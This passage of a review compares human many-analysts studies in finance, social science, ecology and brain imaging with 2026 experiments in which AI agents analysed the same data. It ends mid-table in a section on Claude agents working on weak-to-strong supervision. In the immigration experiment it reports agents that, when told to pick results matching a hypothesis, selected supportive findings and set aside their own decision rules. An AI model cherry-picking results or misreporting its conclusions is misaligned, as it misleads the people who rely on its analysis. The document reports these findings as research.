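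*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a many-analysts study of a method that measures brain activity with light, found somewhat higher agreement. At least 80 percent of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses in one data set, compared with four of nine in the study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues.

Researchers on AI agents have drawn most directly on an example of disagreement from the social sciences. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The main data came from an international survey with six questions on the role of government. Of the 1,253 statistical models that produced results, a little more than half showed no significant effect, a quarter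 showed a significant negative effect and 16.9 percent a significant positive one. Some teams gave separate verdicts for two measures of immigration. Of the resulting 89 verdicts, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that the data couldn't test it. Two verdicts picked at random would agree 45 percent of the time.

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) named this kind of spread the nonstandard error and defined it as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates. It measures how much an estimate changes with a different analyst, whereas a standard error measures how much it would change with a different sample. They gave 164 teams 720 million records of trades in a European stock-index future and asked about yearly trends in six features of the market. For the trend in market efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1 percent a year and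 the nonstandard error was 6.7 percentage points. The typical standard error was 2.5 points, which would correspond to an interquartile range of about 3.4 if sampling error followed a normal distribution. The teams' estimates therefore varied about twice as much as we would expect from sampling error.

One team estimated that market efficiency had risen by 74,491 percent a year, which shows why Menkveld and colleagues measured the spread with an interquartile range instead of a standard deviation. Teams with less extreme estimates also disagreed. For all six hypotheses, the results ranged from significant in one direction to significant in the other, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *New publication*.

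Ecologists differ in similar ways. Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to analyze one of two unpublished data sets in *Same data, different analysts*. Some teams tested whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. The average of their 141 usable estimates was clearly negative, but individual estimates ranged from strongly negative to slightly positive. Other teams tested whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average of their 85 estimates was close to zero, but about a third were statistically significant, some positive and some negative. The teams agreed fairly well about the direction of the clear effect but much less about the weak one.

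All these organizers picked their own topics and may have picked unusually contentious ones. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts produced 504 re-analyses. Of these, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2 percent found the opposite effect.

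For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. If each re-analysis had an independent 74 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only about 22 claims, so disagreement was more concentrated in some claims than chance would predict. Analysts unanimously agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments, but for less than a third of those from observational data.

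The estimates agreed less often than the verdicts. Aczel and colleagues compared them using Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. A third of the new estimates fell within 0.05 of the original, and 57 percent fell within 0.20. The new estimates averaged 0.49, compared with 0.73 for the originals. One likely reason for the drop is that the project included only claims originally backed by a significant result, which favors analyses that happened to give large effects.

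The 74 percent figure may overstate how often separate researchers agree. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that access to the original paper, including its methods, could have drawn the analysts toward the same choices. They also note the opposite possibility, that some analysts looked for a different result so they would have something new to say.

### How much of the spread recorded choices explain

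Breznau and colleagues tried to trace differences in teams' results to differences in their methods. They identified 166 decisions, such as how to measure support for social policies and which type of regression to use, and kept the 107 that at least three teams shared. These decisions and the researchers' characteristics did not explain 95.2 percent of the variance in the estimates, 82.4 percent of the variance between teams, or 80.1 percent of the variance in verdicts. The share of a team's tests that supported its verdict explained only about a third of the variation in verdicts, so teams also interpreted similar numbers differently.

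A team's data and code determine its estimate, so a complete account of the teams' choices would explain nearly all of the spread. The 95 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that most of the spread was random. Choices are hard to account for partly because the effect of one can depend on another. Suppose each team makes two choices, each between options A and B, and its estimate is +1 if it picks the same option both times and −1 if it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, neither choice alone explains any of the variance, but the two together explain all of it.

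Breznau and colleagues searched for such combinations, but with only 87 cases at the team level they could include no more than seven at a time. They also simulated 2,304 possible analyses, in which 23 decisions explained only about 16 percent of the variance. The method therefore seems to leave most of the variation unexplained even when the researchers set up every analysis themselves.

Recorded choices didn't explain much of the variation in brain imaging either. The best predictor of a yes was the smoothness of a team's map, or how much the signal blurred across neighboring points, which accounted for about 4 percent of the variation. The choice of software also appeared to matter, but a second statistical check didn't consistently support that result.

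A single choice can still have a large effect. Some of the finance teams measured market efficiency by comparing price movements over seconds with movements over minutes, while others compared days with months. Menkveld and colleagues ran a multiverse analysis, which repeats the estimate under many combinations of defensible choices to show how each choice changes the result. Comparisons over short intervals tended to show a decline in efficiency, while some over long intervals showed an increase.

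Recorded choices explain little of the spread in results, so two runs that share all of them may still differ in a choice that nobody thought to record.

### Teams that design their own experiments

When analysts receive a finished data set, someone else has already chosen the question, the sample and most of the measures. But the agents in the Virtual Lab had to choose their own starting molecules and scores, as a human team would with the same brief. Re-analysis of fixed data can't show how much people differ in such choices. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* suggests that future projects ask more open-ended questions, for example by letting teams decide which of a referee's decisions to study.

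Landy and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, came closer to this. They recruited 15 teams to design studies of five hypotheses about moral judgment, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. One hypothesis was that people put less trust in a negotiator who opens with an extreme offer. The teams worked separately and wrote their own materials, such as scenarios and questions for participants. Landy and colleagues then randomly assigned each of more than 15,000 participants to one version of each study. Because the assignment was random, differences in who took each version can't explain why the versions gave different results.

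For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the effects ran from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. Differences in teams' skill at designing materials explained almost none of the variation. The pooled results supported two of the hypotheses but not the other three. A single team's study could easily have led to the wrong answer on any of the five.

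In *Competition and Moral Behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams to propose experiments on whether competition affects moral behavior. They received 95 designs and randomly selected 45 to run, with 18,123 participants in total and about 400 per design. Together, the experiments showed that competition makes behavior slightly less moral. But the true effect varied between designs, and Huber and colleagues estimated this variation at about 1.6 times the average standard error of a single experiment.

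Because of that ratio, a larger sample would help little. If one experiment has a standard error of 1 and its design is a random pick from those that researchers might propose, its total uncertainty about the average effect is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9. A hundred times as many participants would cut the standard error to 0.1 but the total only to 1.6. Averaging 45 different designs of the original size would bring the total down to about 0.3. Repeated AI runs that all settle on one design would reduce uncertainty only in the way that adding participants to a single experiment does.

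These figures don't show that teams differ more when they design experiments than when they analyze fixed data. In the finance study, the spread between analysts was about twice the spread expected from sampling, a ratio at least as high as Huber and colleagues found. But such ratios depend on sample size, because more data reduces the standard error without removing differences in method. A fair comparison would need the same teams to work on the same question both ways. Both design projects also gave teams the hypothesis, so they don't show whether separate teams would choose the same question. Simultaneous discoveries are better evidence about that.

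### Prior views and chosen specifications

Researchers might differ because they expect or want different answers. Silberzahn and colleagues asked the leaders of the teams analyzing the soccer data for their opinion before they saw the data, and found little correlation between those opinions and the teams' final estimates (0.14, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.49). By the time the teams submitted their final reports, the correlation had risen to 0.43, seemingly because the leaders had adjusted their beliefs to their results. With 29 teams, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias.

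In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between the researchers' attitudes and their results. But Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reanalyzed the same 1,253 models, comparing teams by the views on immigration policy their members had stated before starting. Teams that favored immigration estimated more positive effects on support for social programs, and teams that opposed it estimated more negative ones. Teams with strong views in either direction also used methods that other participants rated lower, and these models contributed to the gap.

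The two findings can both be true, because a real bias in a small group may explain very little of the total variance. Suppose one team in ten holds strong views that shift its estimate by half a standard deviation. This bias would account for only about 2 percent of the variance across all teams, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who relied on one of the biased teams. The evidence for bias is still only a correlation, and researchers with different views may also have had different training.

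Borjas and Breznau's result suggests one reason AI runs could be more alike than human teams. A group of human teams includes people who hope for opposite answers, so their biases may partly cancel out, whereas all runs of one model share any bias it has.

### Vague questions and weak analyses

Many-analysts studies may exaggerate disagreement if the question is vague. The soccer question has at least two reasonable readings. If it means whether players with dark skin get more red cards overall, an analyst should compare the groups directly. If it means whether referees treat similar players differently, the analyst should adjust for characteristics such as position, since defenders may foul more often than forwards. Twenty of the 29 teams adjusted for position, and three adjusted for none of the listed player or referee characteristics, so some of the teams may have been correctly answering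 different questions.

The sociologist Per Engzell raised concerns of this sort about the immigration study. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agree that careful hypotheses and causal reasoning are needed, but explain that they were trying to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might test it. A vague question suits that purpose. How a team interprets a loose question is also part of its design, so if twenty AI runs all read the soccer question the same way while human teams split, the difference is worth measuring. The comparison only works if both groups get the same wording.

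Teams seem to differ less when the question is more precise. In the finance study, estimates varied less for hypotheses that required fewer decisions from analysts, such as whether clients' share of trading had changed, than for an abstract one about market efficiency.

Stricter instructions have had less predictable effects. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) had 146 teams estimate the effect of an immigration policy on employment three times. In the first round, with few constraints, the interquartile range of the estimates was 3.1 percentage points. The range rose to 4.0 when the organizers prescribed a research design, largely because teams didn't follow the instructions exactly. It fell to 2.4 when the organizers also provided pre-cleaned data. Most of the original spread remained even when teams were given the same question,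 design and cleaned data.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement is that some analysts did poor work. If so, results should differ less among more expert teams and among higher-rated analyses, but the evidence on this is mixed.

| Study | Expertise of the analysts | Peer ratings of the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Similar spread among more and less expert teams | Median odds ratio of 1.31 for higher-rated analyses and 1.28 for the rest |
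| Menkveld and colleagues | Spread 2.8 percent larger for each standard deviation of team quality | Spread 33.3 percent smaller for each standard deviation of rating |
| Gould and colleagues | Not among the reported comparisons | No strong relation to distance from the average result |
| Aczel and colleagues | No clear pattern | Conclusions held up more often for medium-rated analyses than for high-rated ones |

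Aczel and colleagues cite the finance study as further evidence that quality ratings don't explain the results, but the version published in 2024 reports the clear reduction shown in the table. Menkveld and colleagues also measured the spread across the middle 80 percent of estimates instead of the middle half, and found it was smaller for better teams as well as for better-rated work. Quality filters may therefore remove extreme results more than they reduce the differences among ordinary ones. Their usefulness also depends on what reviewers can see, since a reviewer who reads only a description of the method may miss a mistake in the code. In the immigration study, some teams changed their results after the organizers failed to reproduce them and found coding errors or models the teams hadn't intended.

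Feedback had a larger effect. After the finance teams submitted their first results, each team received comments from two anonymous reviewers, then saw the five highest-rated papers, and finally could revise its estimates without supplying new code. Over the whole process, the nonstandard error fell by 47.2 percent. Some of this drop probably came from correcting mistakes, but teams could also move toward the highly rated papers simply because they had seen them. The human teams' first results are therefore the right baseline for comparison with AI runs that have no contact with one another.

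### Errors that separate teams share

Human teams can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The classic evidence comes from software engineering, where some engineers hoped to build reliable systems by having several teams write the same program separately, then using the output that most of the programs agreed on. This works best if the programs fail independently, because then most of them will rarely be wrong at the same time.

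Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time.

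Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

This could happen without the students copying from one another. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 1 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But both face the same hard inputs, so they fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all inputs, or one in 100,000, which is ten times as often.

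Some parts of data analysis are hard in this way too. For two of the brain-imaging hypotheses, seven teams produced maps opposite to the main group's. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues examined the models and found that four of the seven teams had made essentially the same error of not properly separating the brain's response to the size of a possible gain from its general response to the task.

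## Do AI agents analyse the same data as human teams do?

In 2026, two groups repeated human many-analysts studies with AI agents. Huang, Menkveld and Yu, in *AI “Errors”*, used the finance questions and found that the agent's methods varied less than those of the human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues used the immigration question and concluded that agents' methods were at least as diverse as those of human teams. The two groups measured diversity differently, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

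### The finance questions

Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same six questions about yearly market trends that the 164 human teams had answered, and collected results from 158 runs. Their prompt combined the instructions, website text and emails that the human teams had received.

The agent, GPT-5.2, never saw the data, because an agreement with the exchange operator Deutsche Börse barred the researchers from sharing it with a language model. It received a description of each column and nine sample rows, and wrote a program that the researchers ran on their own computers. If the program crashed or left out an estimate, the agent got the error message and could rewrite the code up to eight times. It couldn't plot the data, notice a month with unusual data or reconsider an estimate that made no sense.

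Human teams had reported their choices in a survey. To get the same information about the AI runs, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each finished program in a separate step, using a list of forks and options from the human study. For each fork, it picked one main option, cited lines of code as evidence and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The model didn't have this list when it wrote the programs, so the list couldn't influence its choices. But if no option fit, GPT-5.2 had to pick the closest one, which could make unusual methods look standard.

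The table shows some of the choices for two questions: whether the market became more efficient, which takes many decisions to answer, and whether clients' share of trading changed, which takes few.

| Choice | Efficiency: humans | Efficiency: AI | Client share: humans | Client share: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
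| Analyze daily values | 32% | 1% | 37% | 3% |
| Trim or cap outliers | 34% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Drop trades near the open and close | 24% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Exclude certain days | 16% | 1% | 16% | 1% |

The human teams and the AI agent differed most in how they calculated a trend. Most human teams computed the percentage change from each period to the next and averaged those changes, while every GPT-5.2 run fitted a straight line through the values. By the entropy measure, the human teams used an effective 2.4 methods for this choice on the efficiency question, and the agent used one. The agent varied more than the human teams in how it measured client volume, using euros in 51 percent of runs and contracts in the rest, compared with the human teams' split of 30 to 70.

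Huang and colleagues also tested three other OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) and describe their choices as qualitatively similar. The four models did clean the data similarly. For the efficiency question, none of their 620 runs treated outliers, and only one dropped trades near the open or close. They differed more in how they measured the trend. GPT-5.2 never averaged relative changes in its 158 runs, but the other three models did so in 169 of their 462 runs (37 percent). Only some models, including GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models that Gao and Xiao tested, therefore avoid that method entirely.

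### Narrower estimates, and sometimes different ones

The next table compares the estimates that the teams and the agent reported. The medians are in percent a year, and the widths of the middle half and the middle 80 percent are in percentage points. "Trading cost" means the realized spread, roughly what traders pay for immediate execution.

| Yearly trend in | Median: humans | Median: AI | Middle half: humans | Middle half: AI | Middle 80%: humans | Middle 80%: AI |
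|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Trading cost | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Client share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Clients' trading cost | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 | 248.5 | 11.5 |

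Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates are generally less dispersed than human ones. The evidence is stronger for extreme estimates than for ordinary ones. The middle 80 percent of estimates spanned a narrower range for AI than for humans on five of the six questions, but the middle half did so on only three.

Anderson–Darling tests showed significant differences between the human and AI estimates for every question except overall trading cost. The test statistic was largest for client share, even though the medians differed by only 0.4 points. The statistic was large because almost all the agent's estimates were −3.7, while the human estimates were spread out.

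Clients' use of market orders is the one question on which the agent produced far more extreme results than the humans, with estimates as high as a rise of 981 percent a year. This may be because the column that identifies market orders starts in November 2009. A program that counted all earlier trades as other kinds of orders would find a huge rise that never happened, an error that a human who plotted the series would probably have noticed.

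Huang and colleagues also compared standardized estimates. They matched each human team and AI run to the nearest of a fixed set of analysis paths (1,440 for the efficiency question) and used the estimate from that path. This removes the effects of coding mistakes and unlisted choices, so any remaining difference comes from the recorded choices. The middle half of the standardized estimates spanned a narrower range for the AI runs than for the human teams on all six questions. On clients' use of market orders, the standardized AI estimates ranged only from −1.1 to −0.1, so the recorded choices can't explain the figure of 981.

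Standardizing also moved the AI and human medians further apart on three of the four complex questions. For market efficiency, the AI median became a rise of 3.5 percent a year and the human median a fall of 4.8 percent. The gap was 8.3 points, compared with 0.9 in the estimates that the teams and the agent reported. The reported results therefore give some support to the claim that AI estimates shift on complex questions, but the size of the shift depends heavily on how well the recorded paths represent what each team did.

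To check whether weak human work caused the gap, Huang and colleagues picked out the eight teams in the top quarter for academic credentials, reproducible code and peer ratings. These teams' standardized median for market efficiency was −4.5, close to that of all the human teams. But the middle half of their estimates spanned a narrower range than the AI's on both trading-cost questions, so the agent's results aren't clearly more consistent than those of the best human teams. O'Donovan (2026), discussing the paper in the conference slides *AI “Errors”*, warns that eight teams are too few to show much.

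### Which choices cause the difference

Huang and colleagues used quantile regression to trace the gap to particular analytic choices. This method estimates how one point in a distribution, such as the median or the lower quartile, differs between analyses that took an option and analyses that didn't. They scored each option by multiplying that estimate by the difference between the share of AI runs and the share of human teams that chose it. An option scores high only if it is associated with different results and the two groups choose it at different rates.

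For market efficiency, analyses that averaged relative changes had a median 2.83 points lower than the others. AI runs chose this option 58 percentage points less often than humans did, so its score is (−2.83) × (−0.58), or about 1.6. Leaving outliers alone scores only 0.59 × 0.34, or about 0.2. The choice of trend method therefore seems to matter most.

These scores rank the options, but they don't add up to the total gap, and a high score doesn't prove that an option caused the difference. Huang and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with two forks, where switching options raised the average estimate by 8 points at the first fork and by 2 at the second. The method ranked the forks correctly, with scores of 1.61 and 0.50. But the choices at the two forks were unrelated in that test, while GPT-5.2's actual choices tended to be correlated, more so than the humans' were. When choices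 are correlated, the method can attribute one fork's effect to another.

A second method removes every analysis that made a particular choice and tests whether the remaining human and AI estimates still differ. By this method, the most important choice for market efficiency was to keep all trading days, because removing the analyses that did so cut the test statistic from 107 to 3.5. But 157 of the 158 AI runs had kept all days, so the test after removal compared the remaining human analyses with a single AI run, and the drop is weak evidence that the choice matters.

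### When a difference is an improvement

Huang and colleagues call any systematic departure from the human results an "AI error", but they take no position on which group is right. They suggest that the AI runs did better to avoid averaging daily relative changes, a method that can give absurd results. In a short post also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) notes that some standardized human estimates fall below −100,000 percent a year, and calls the absence of such estimates from the AI runs a benevolent kind of error.

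Suppose, for example, that a measure alternates daily between 100 and 110. The daily changes are +10 percent and −9.1 percent, which average about +0.45 percent. Over 250 trading days, these changes add up to a rise of about 114 percent, but a straight line fitted to the same values would be almost flat.

Huang and colleagues describe the problem as a downward bias, and in slides on the paper, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) derive it from Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of curved functions. But the direction of the bias depends on how successive changes are related. If M₁ and M₂ are the ratios of each day's value to the previous day's, then

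E[M₁M₂] = E[M₁]E[M₂] + Cov(M₁, M₂)

The left side is the average change over two days, and the first term on the right is the result of compounding the daily averages. Compounding gives too low a figure only if the covariance is positive, meaning large changes tend to follow large ones. In the alternating example the covariance is negative, so the bias is upward. In the finance results, analyses of daily values had a lower quartile about 1,560 points lower for market efficiency, but an upper quartile 324 points higher for client share. The method is unreliable either way, so the agent was probably right to avoid it.

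The lack of outlier treatment is harder to judge because the agent couldn't see whether there were any outliers. O'Donovan suggests reserving the word "error" for clear mistakes, such as wrong units or faulty code, and calling other departures "divergences". By that standard, the 981 percent rise in market orders is probably an error and the straight-line trend is a divergence.

O'Donovan also asks whether the differences come from the model or from the prompt. The human teams had to write a short paper, which forced them to justify their choices, while the agent only had to supply working code. One coding requirement was to "compute the metrics month by month", which could by itself explain why so few runs used daily values. O'Donovan proposes comparing the unguided agent with one that has a checklist, or one that must plan, criticize and revise its analysis.

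### The immigration question

The 20 Claude Code runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and the 20 Codex runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Unlike the finance agent, these agents could open the data, install software and search the web. In each run, the agent wrote a research plan before doing any analysis, then carried it out and stated a conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the results with those of 20 human teams they picked at random from the original 73.

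Claude Code produced an average of 53 specifications per run, compared with 18 per run for Codex and 16 per human team. The totals varied a lot within each group, and three Codex runs had only two specifications each. Alizadeh and colleagues also counted the combinations of policy questions and immigration measures in each plan, and found an average of about 20 for Claude Code, 19 for Codex and 10 for the human teams. The agents' counts were higher partly because the prompt required them to cover all six policy questions.

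The agents strongly favoured modelling choices that few human teams made. Codex and Claude Code both controlled for GDP per person in every model, compared with 8 percent of human models. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 84 percent of its models and Claude Code in 60 percent, compared with 8 percent among humans.

Human teams reduced the survey answers to two categories, such as for and against, in 64 percent of their models. Codex never did this, and Claude Code did it in about 1 percent of its models. The human teams had started by replicating an earlier study that used two categories, while the agents only read about that replication in the prompt. Some human teams may have kept the method because they already had working code for it, which would be a small example of path dependence among humans.

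Both agents also varied the countries less than the human teams did. Half of the Claude Code runs and 30 percent of the Codex runs used the same 13 rich democracies as the earlier study in at least one model, compared with 25 percent of human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10 percent of Claude Code runs and 5 percent of Codex runs did. The prompt may again have contributed, since it included an instruction to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies. However, the agents used the 1996 and 2016 survey waves more often than the humans did, so their samples weren't narrower in every respect.

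The next table gives the median Jaccard similarity between specifications from each pair of groups.

| | Humans | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Codex | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Claude Code | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The two agents come from different companies, yet their specifications resemble each other more than they resemble the human ones. Codex's choices are not necessarily as varied as the humans', even though the human–human and Codex–human figures are equal.

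Despite these differences in method, the results were broadly similar. On average across teams or runs, 59 percent of human estimates, 77 percent of Claude Code's and 61 percent of Codex's had confidence intervals that included zero. But Alizadeh and colleagues also compared the full distributions of estimates for the six policy questions and a combined scale, and found significant differences. Claude Code's estimates differed from the human ones on housing, health and the combined scale, and Codex's differed on old-age support and the combined scale.

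In a separate experiment, the agents had to reproduce 72 published figures from the earlier study. Given only a description of the study's methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69 percent of the figures and Codex for 78 percent, but they almost never matched the exact numbers. With the original code, they matched all of them. Much of the remaining variation came from choices that the published article didn't mention, such as how to treat a numeric code for people who had not stated their income. Runs handled these details differently, which changed the number of people in the analysis by as many as 1,000. Such details would be easy to miss in a list of design choices.

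### Telling the agents what to find

Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with two changes to the prompt. In the first, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed for either agent, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Supportive verdicts rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, changes small enough to be due to chance.

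Alizadeh and colleagues say that this prompt reorganized the agents' methods, but none of the individual shifts was statistically detectable. Claude Code, for example, included Italy about 38 percentage points more often, and Codex added separate baselines for countries and years about 28 points more often. If a choice normally appears in half the runs, the difference between two groups of 20 runs has a standard error of about 16 points. With more than a hundred choices to compare, some shifts this large would probably appear even if the prompt had no effect.

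The second change was to ask the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. But the average share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19 to 26 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

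This combination is possible because an agent can select results without producing different ones. If 19 percent of the 53 estimates in a typical Claude Code run are significantly negative, the agent already has about ten supportive results to choose from. The agent was also following an explicit instruction, so the experiment measures how easily a user can steer its conclusions rather than a hidden bias. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that no human team received a similar instruction, so it is unclear whether people would have behaved differently.

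They attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule defines in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six effects must be negative and significant. Under the normal prompt, 11 of 20 Claude Code plans contained such a rule. Under the new prompt, eight of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one reported support.

But missing rules can't explain most of the change. Under the normal prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reported support, and both supportive verdicts came from runs without one. Under the new prompt, at least six of the eight runs with a rule reported support. If the only change had been three more plans without a rule, we would expect about three supportive verdicts instead of 18. What happened after the planning stage probably mattered more, since an agent can write a strict rule and then ignore it. Ten of the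 20 conclusions under the normal prompt quoted a rule from the plan, but only two did under the new prompt.

### Variety within a run and between runs

Huang and colleagues kept one estimate per question from each run, so their results show only how much runs differ from one another. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification, which includes the variety within a run. The two measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose 20 agent runs all try the same 50 specifications, while 20 human teams try 16 each, six shared by all teams and ten unique to each. A single run covers more specifications than a single team (50 against 16), but all the runs together still cover only 50, while the teams together cover 206.

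The claim that Codex matches human diversity therefore holds for the number of specifications it tries, but not for how much they differ. Its specifications resemble one another much more than the human ones do, and repeated checks within single runs can't explain this. About 8 percent of the pairs come from the same run, and even if all of those were identical, removing them would lower the average similarity only from 0.70 to about 0.67. GPT-5.2 was also narrower than the human teams on the finance questions.

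Claude Code's specifications appear to be as varied as the human ones, but that result may come partly from errors in coding its choices. In the coded data, 61.22 percent of its models include France, and the same percentage include Sweden, Germany and each of ten other countries. It seems unlikely that nearly 40 percent of its models of rich welfare states left out all 13. Claude Code often chose countries by a rule instead of listing them, so the text patterns that Alizadeh and colleagues used may have missed them. If two identical specifications each contain 13 countries and 20 other choices, missing the countries in one of them lowers their measured similarity from 1 to 20/33, or 0.61.

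Such errors do happen in the coded verdicts. Under the normal prompt, 61 percent of Claude Code's models were coded as supportive, but people who read the conclusions found support in only two runs. Even if those were the two largest runs, they could contain at most about 20 percent of the models. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that the codes are only approximate. One Claude Code run clearly tries more specifications than a typical human team, but these data don't establish that 20 runs together are as varied as 20 teams.

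The assignments also encouraged different amounts of variety. The finance prompt asked for one measure and one estimate per question, so the agent had no reason to report alternatives. The immigration prompt asked for a plan with sensitivity analyses, which repeat a test under different assumptions. An agent that always picks the same main method could look very narrow on the first assignment and fairly broad on the second. Access to the data probably helped too, since Claude Code and Codex could respond to problems that GPT-5.2 couldn't know about.

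Even the finance comparison may exaggerate how uniform AI research would be, because it includes many people but only one model. O'Donovan suggests adding models from other companies. Judging by the immigration results, this would help, but perhaps not much, since specifications from Codex and Claude Code had a median similarity of 0.55.

The agents may also have been exposed to the human studies. Huang and colleagues blocked web searches and told GPT-5.2 not to use the published finance study. When given the first halves of passages from the study, the model failed to complete them correctly. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out exposure, but argue that any exposure would most likely have made the agent more like the humans. That isn't certain, because the published study warns about averaging relative changes, and a model that had learned from it might therefore have avoided the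 most popular human method.

Exposure to the human results is a bigger concern in the immigration experiment. The agents could search the web, and the human study had been public since 2022. The prompt barred them from consulting published results, but it also included an earlier study's finding of no general effect. Their mostly negative verdicts are therefore weak evidence that they would have reached the human teams' conclusion on their own.

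## Do AI agents choose the same methods and steps as human researchers?

When the data are fixed, an agent can only choose how to analyze them. In more open projects, it also chooses which methods to develop, which experiments to run and when to change course. Several studies from 2026 followed agents through such projects and found that the agents tend to settle on a few popular methods. It is less clear from these studies whether human researchers would do the same, because the people in them usually had a different task from the agents.

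### Nine agents on one problem

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable AI model with labels from a less capable one. Researchers study it as a small version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. A weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, often wrongly, and the agents looked for the best way to train a stronger model with those judgments. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

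(trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80 percent, a method that brings it to 70 percent scores 0.5.

Each agent worked in its own computing environment and decided for itself what to test. It could post findings to a shared forum, read the other agents' posts and download their code. It could also submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times.

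Wen and colleagues gave each agent in one team of nine a different, deliberately vague starting direction. In two examples from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent's prompt suggested interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's suggested giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine started without separate directions.

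To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and combining several models. At each step they computed the entropy of the families across the agents. Nine agents can use at most nine families at once, so the maximum is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

The team without separate directions quickly concentrated on a few families, especially self-training. The team with separate directions stayed varied and made faster progress, reaching a score of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined agent time. Late entropy values need some care because the maximum falls as agents finish, to only 2.32 bits with five agents left, the smallest group that Wen and colleagues included. This falling maximum can't explain the first team's loss of variety, which happened early.

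Nine agents that share a forum count as a single run, so this experiment compared one run of each kind. It measured convergence within a team, and the agents may have agreed because they started with the same inclinations or because they read one another's results. Shared inclinations probably played a part. During development, Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, when there were no results to copy, and that pool was also heavily skewed toward self-training. Measuring how much the forum added would take an experiment that controls what the agents can read.

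The more varied team also owed much of its variety to people, since the researchers supplied the opening directions.

### What the two human researchers did

Two of the human researchers spent seven days on the same problem, and their best score was 0.23. Anthropic reports that even the agents without separate directions scored almost three times as high. But the researchers were tuning four published methods to provide a baseline, while the agents could invent new ones.

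The ideas behind the two groups' methods can still be compared. Wen and colleagues describe five agent methods in detail, and the table pairs each of the four methods that the researchers tuned with the most closely related of these five.

| Human-tuned method | Related agent method | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Train on all the weak model's labels | Estimate when the weak model is likely to be wrong, correct its labels, and repeat after training | 0.78 |
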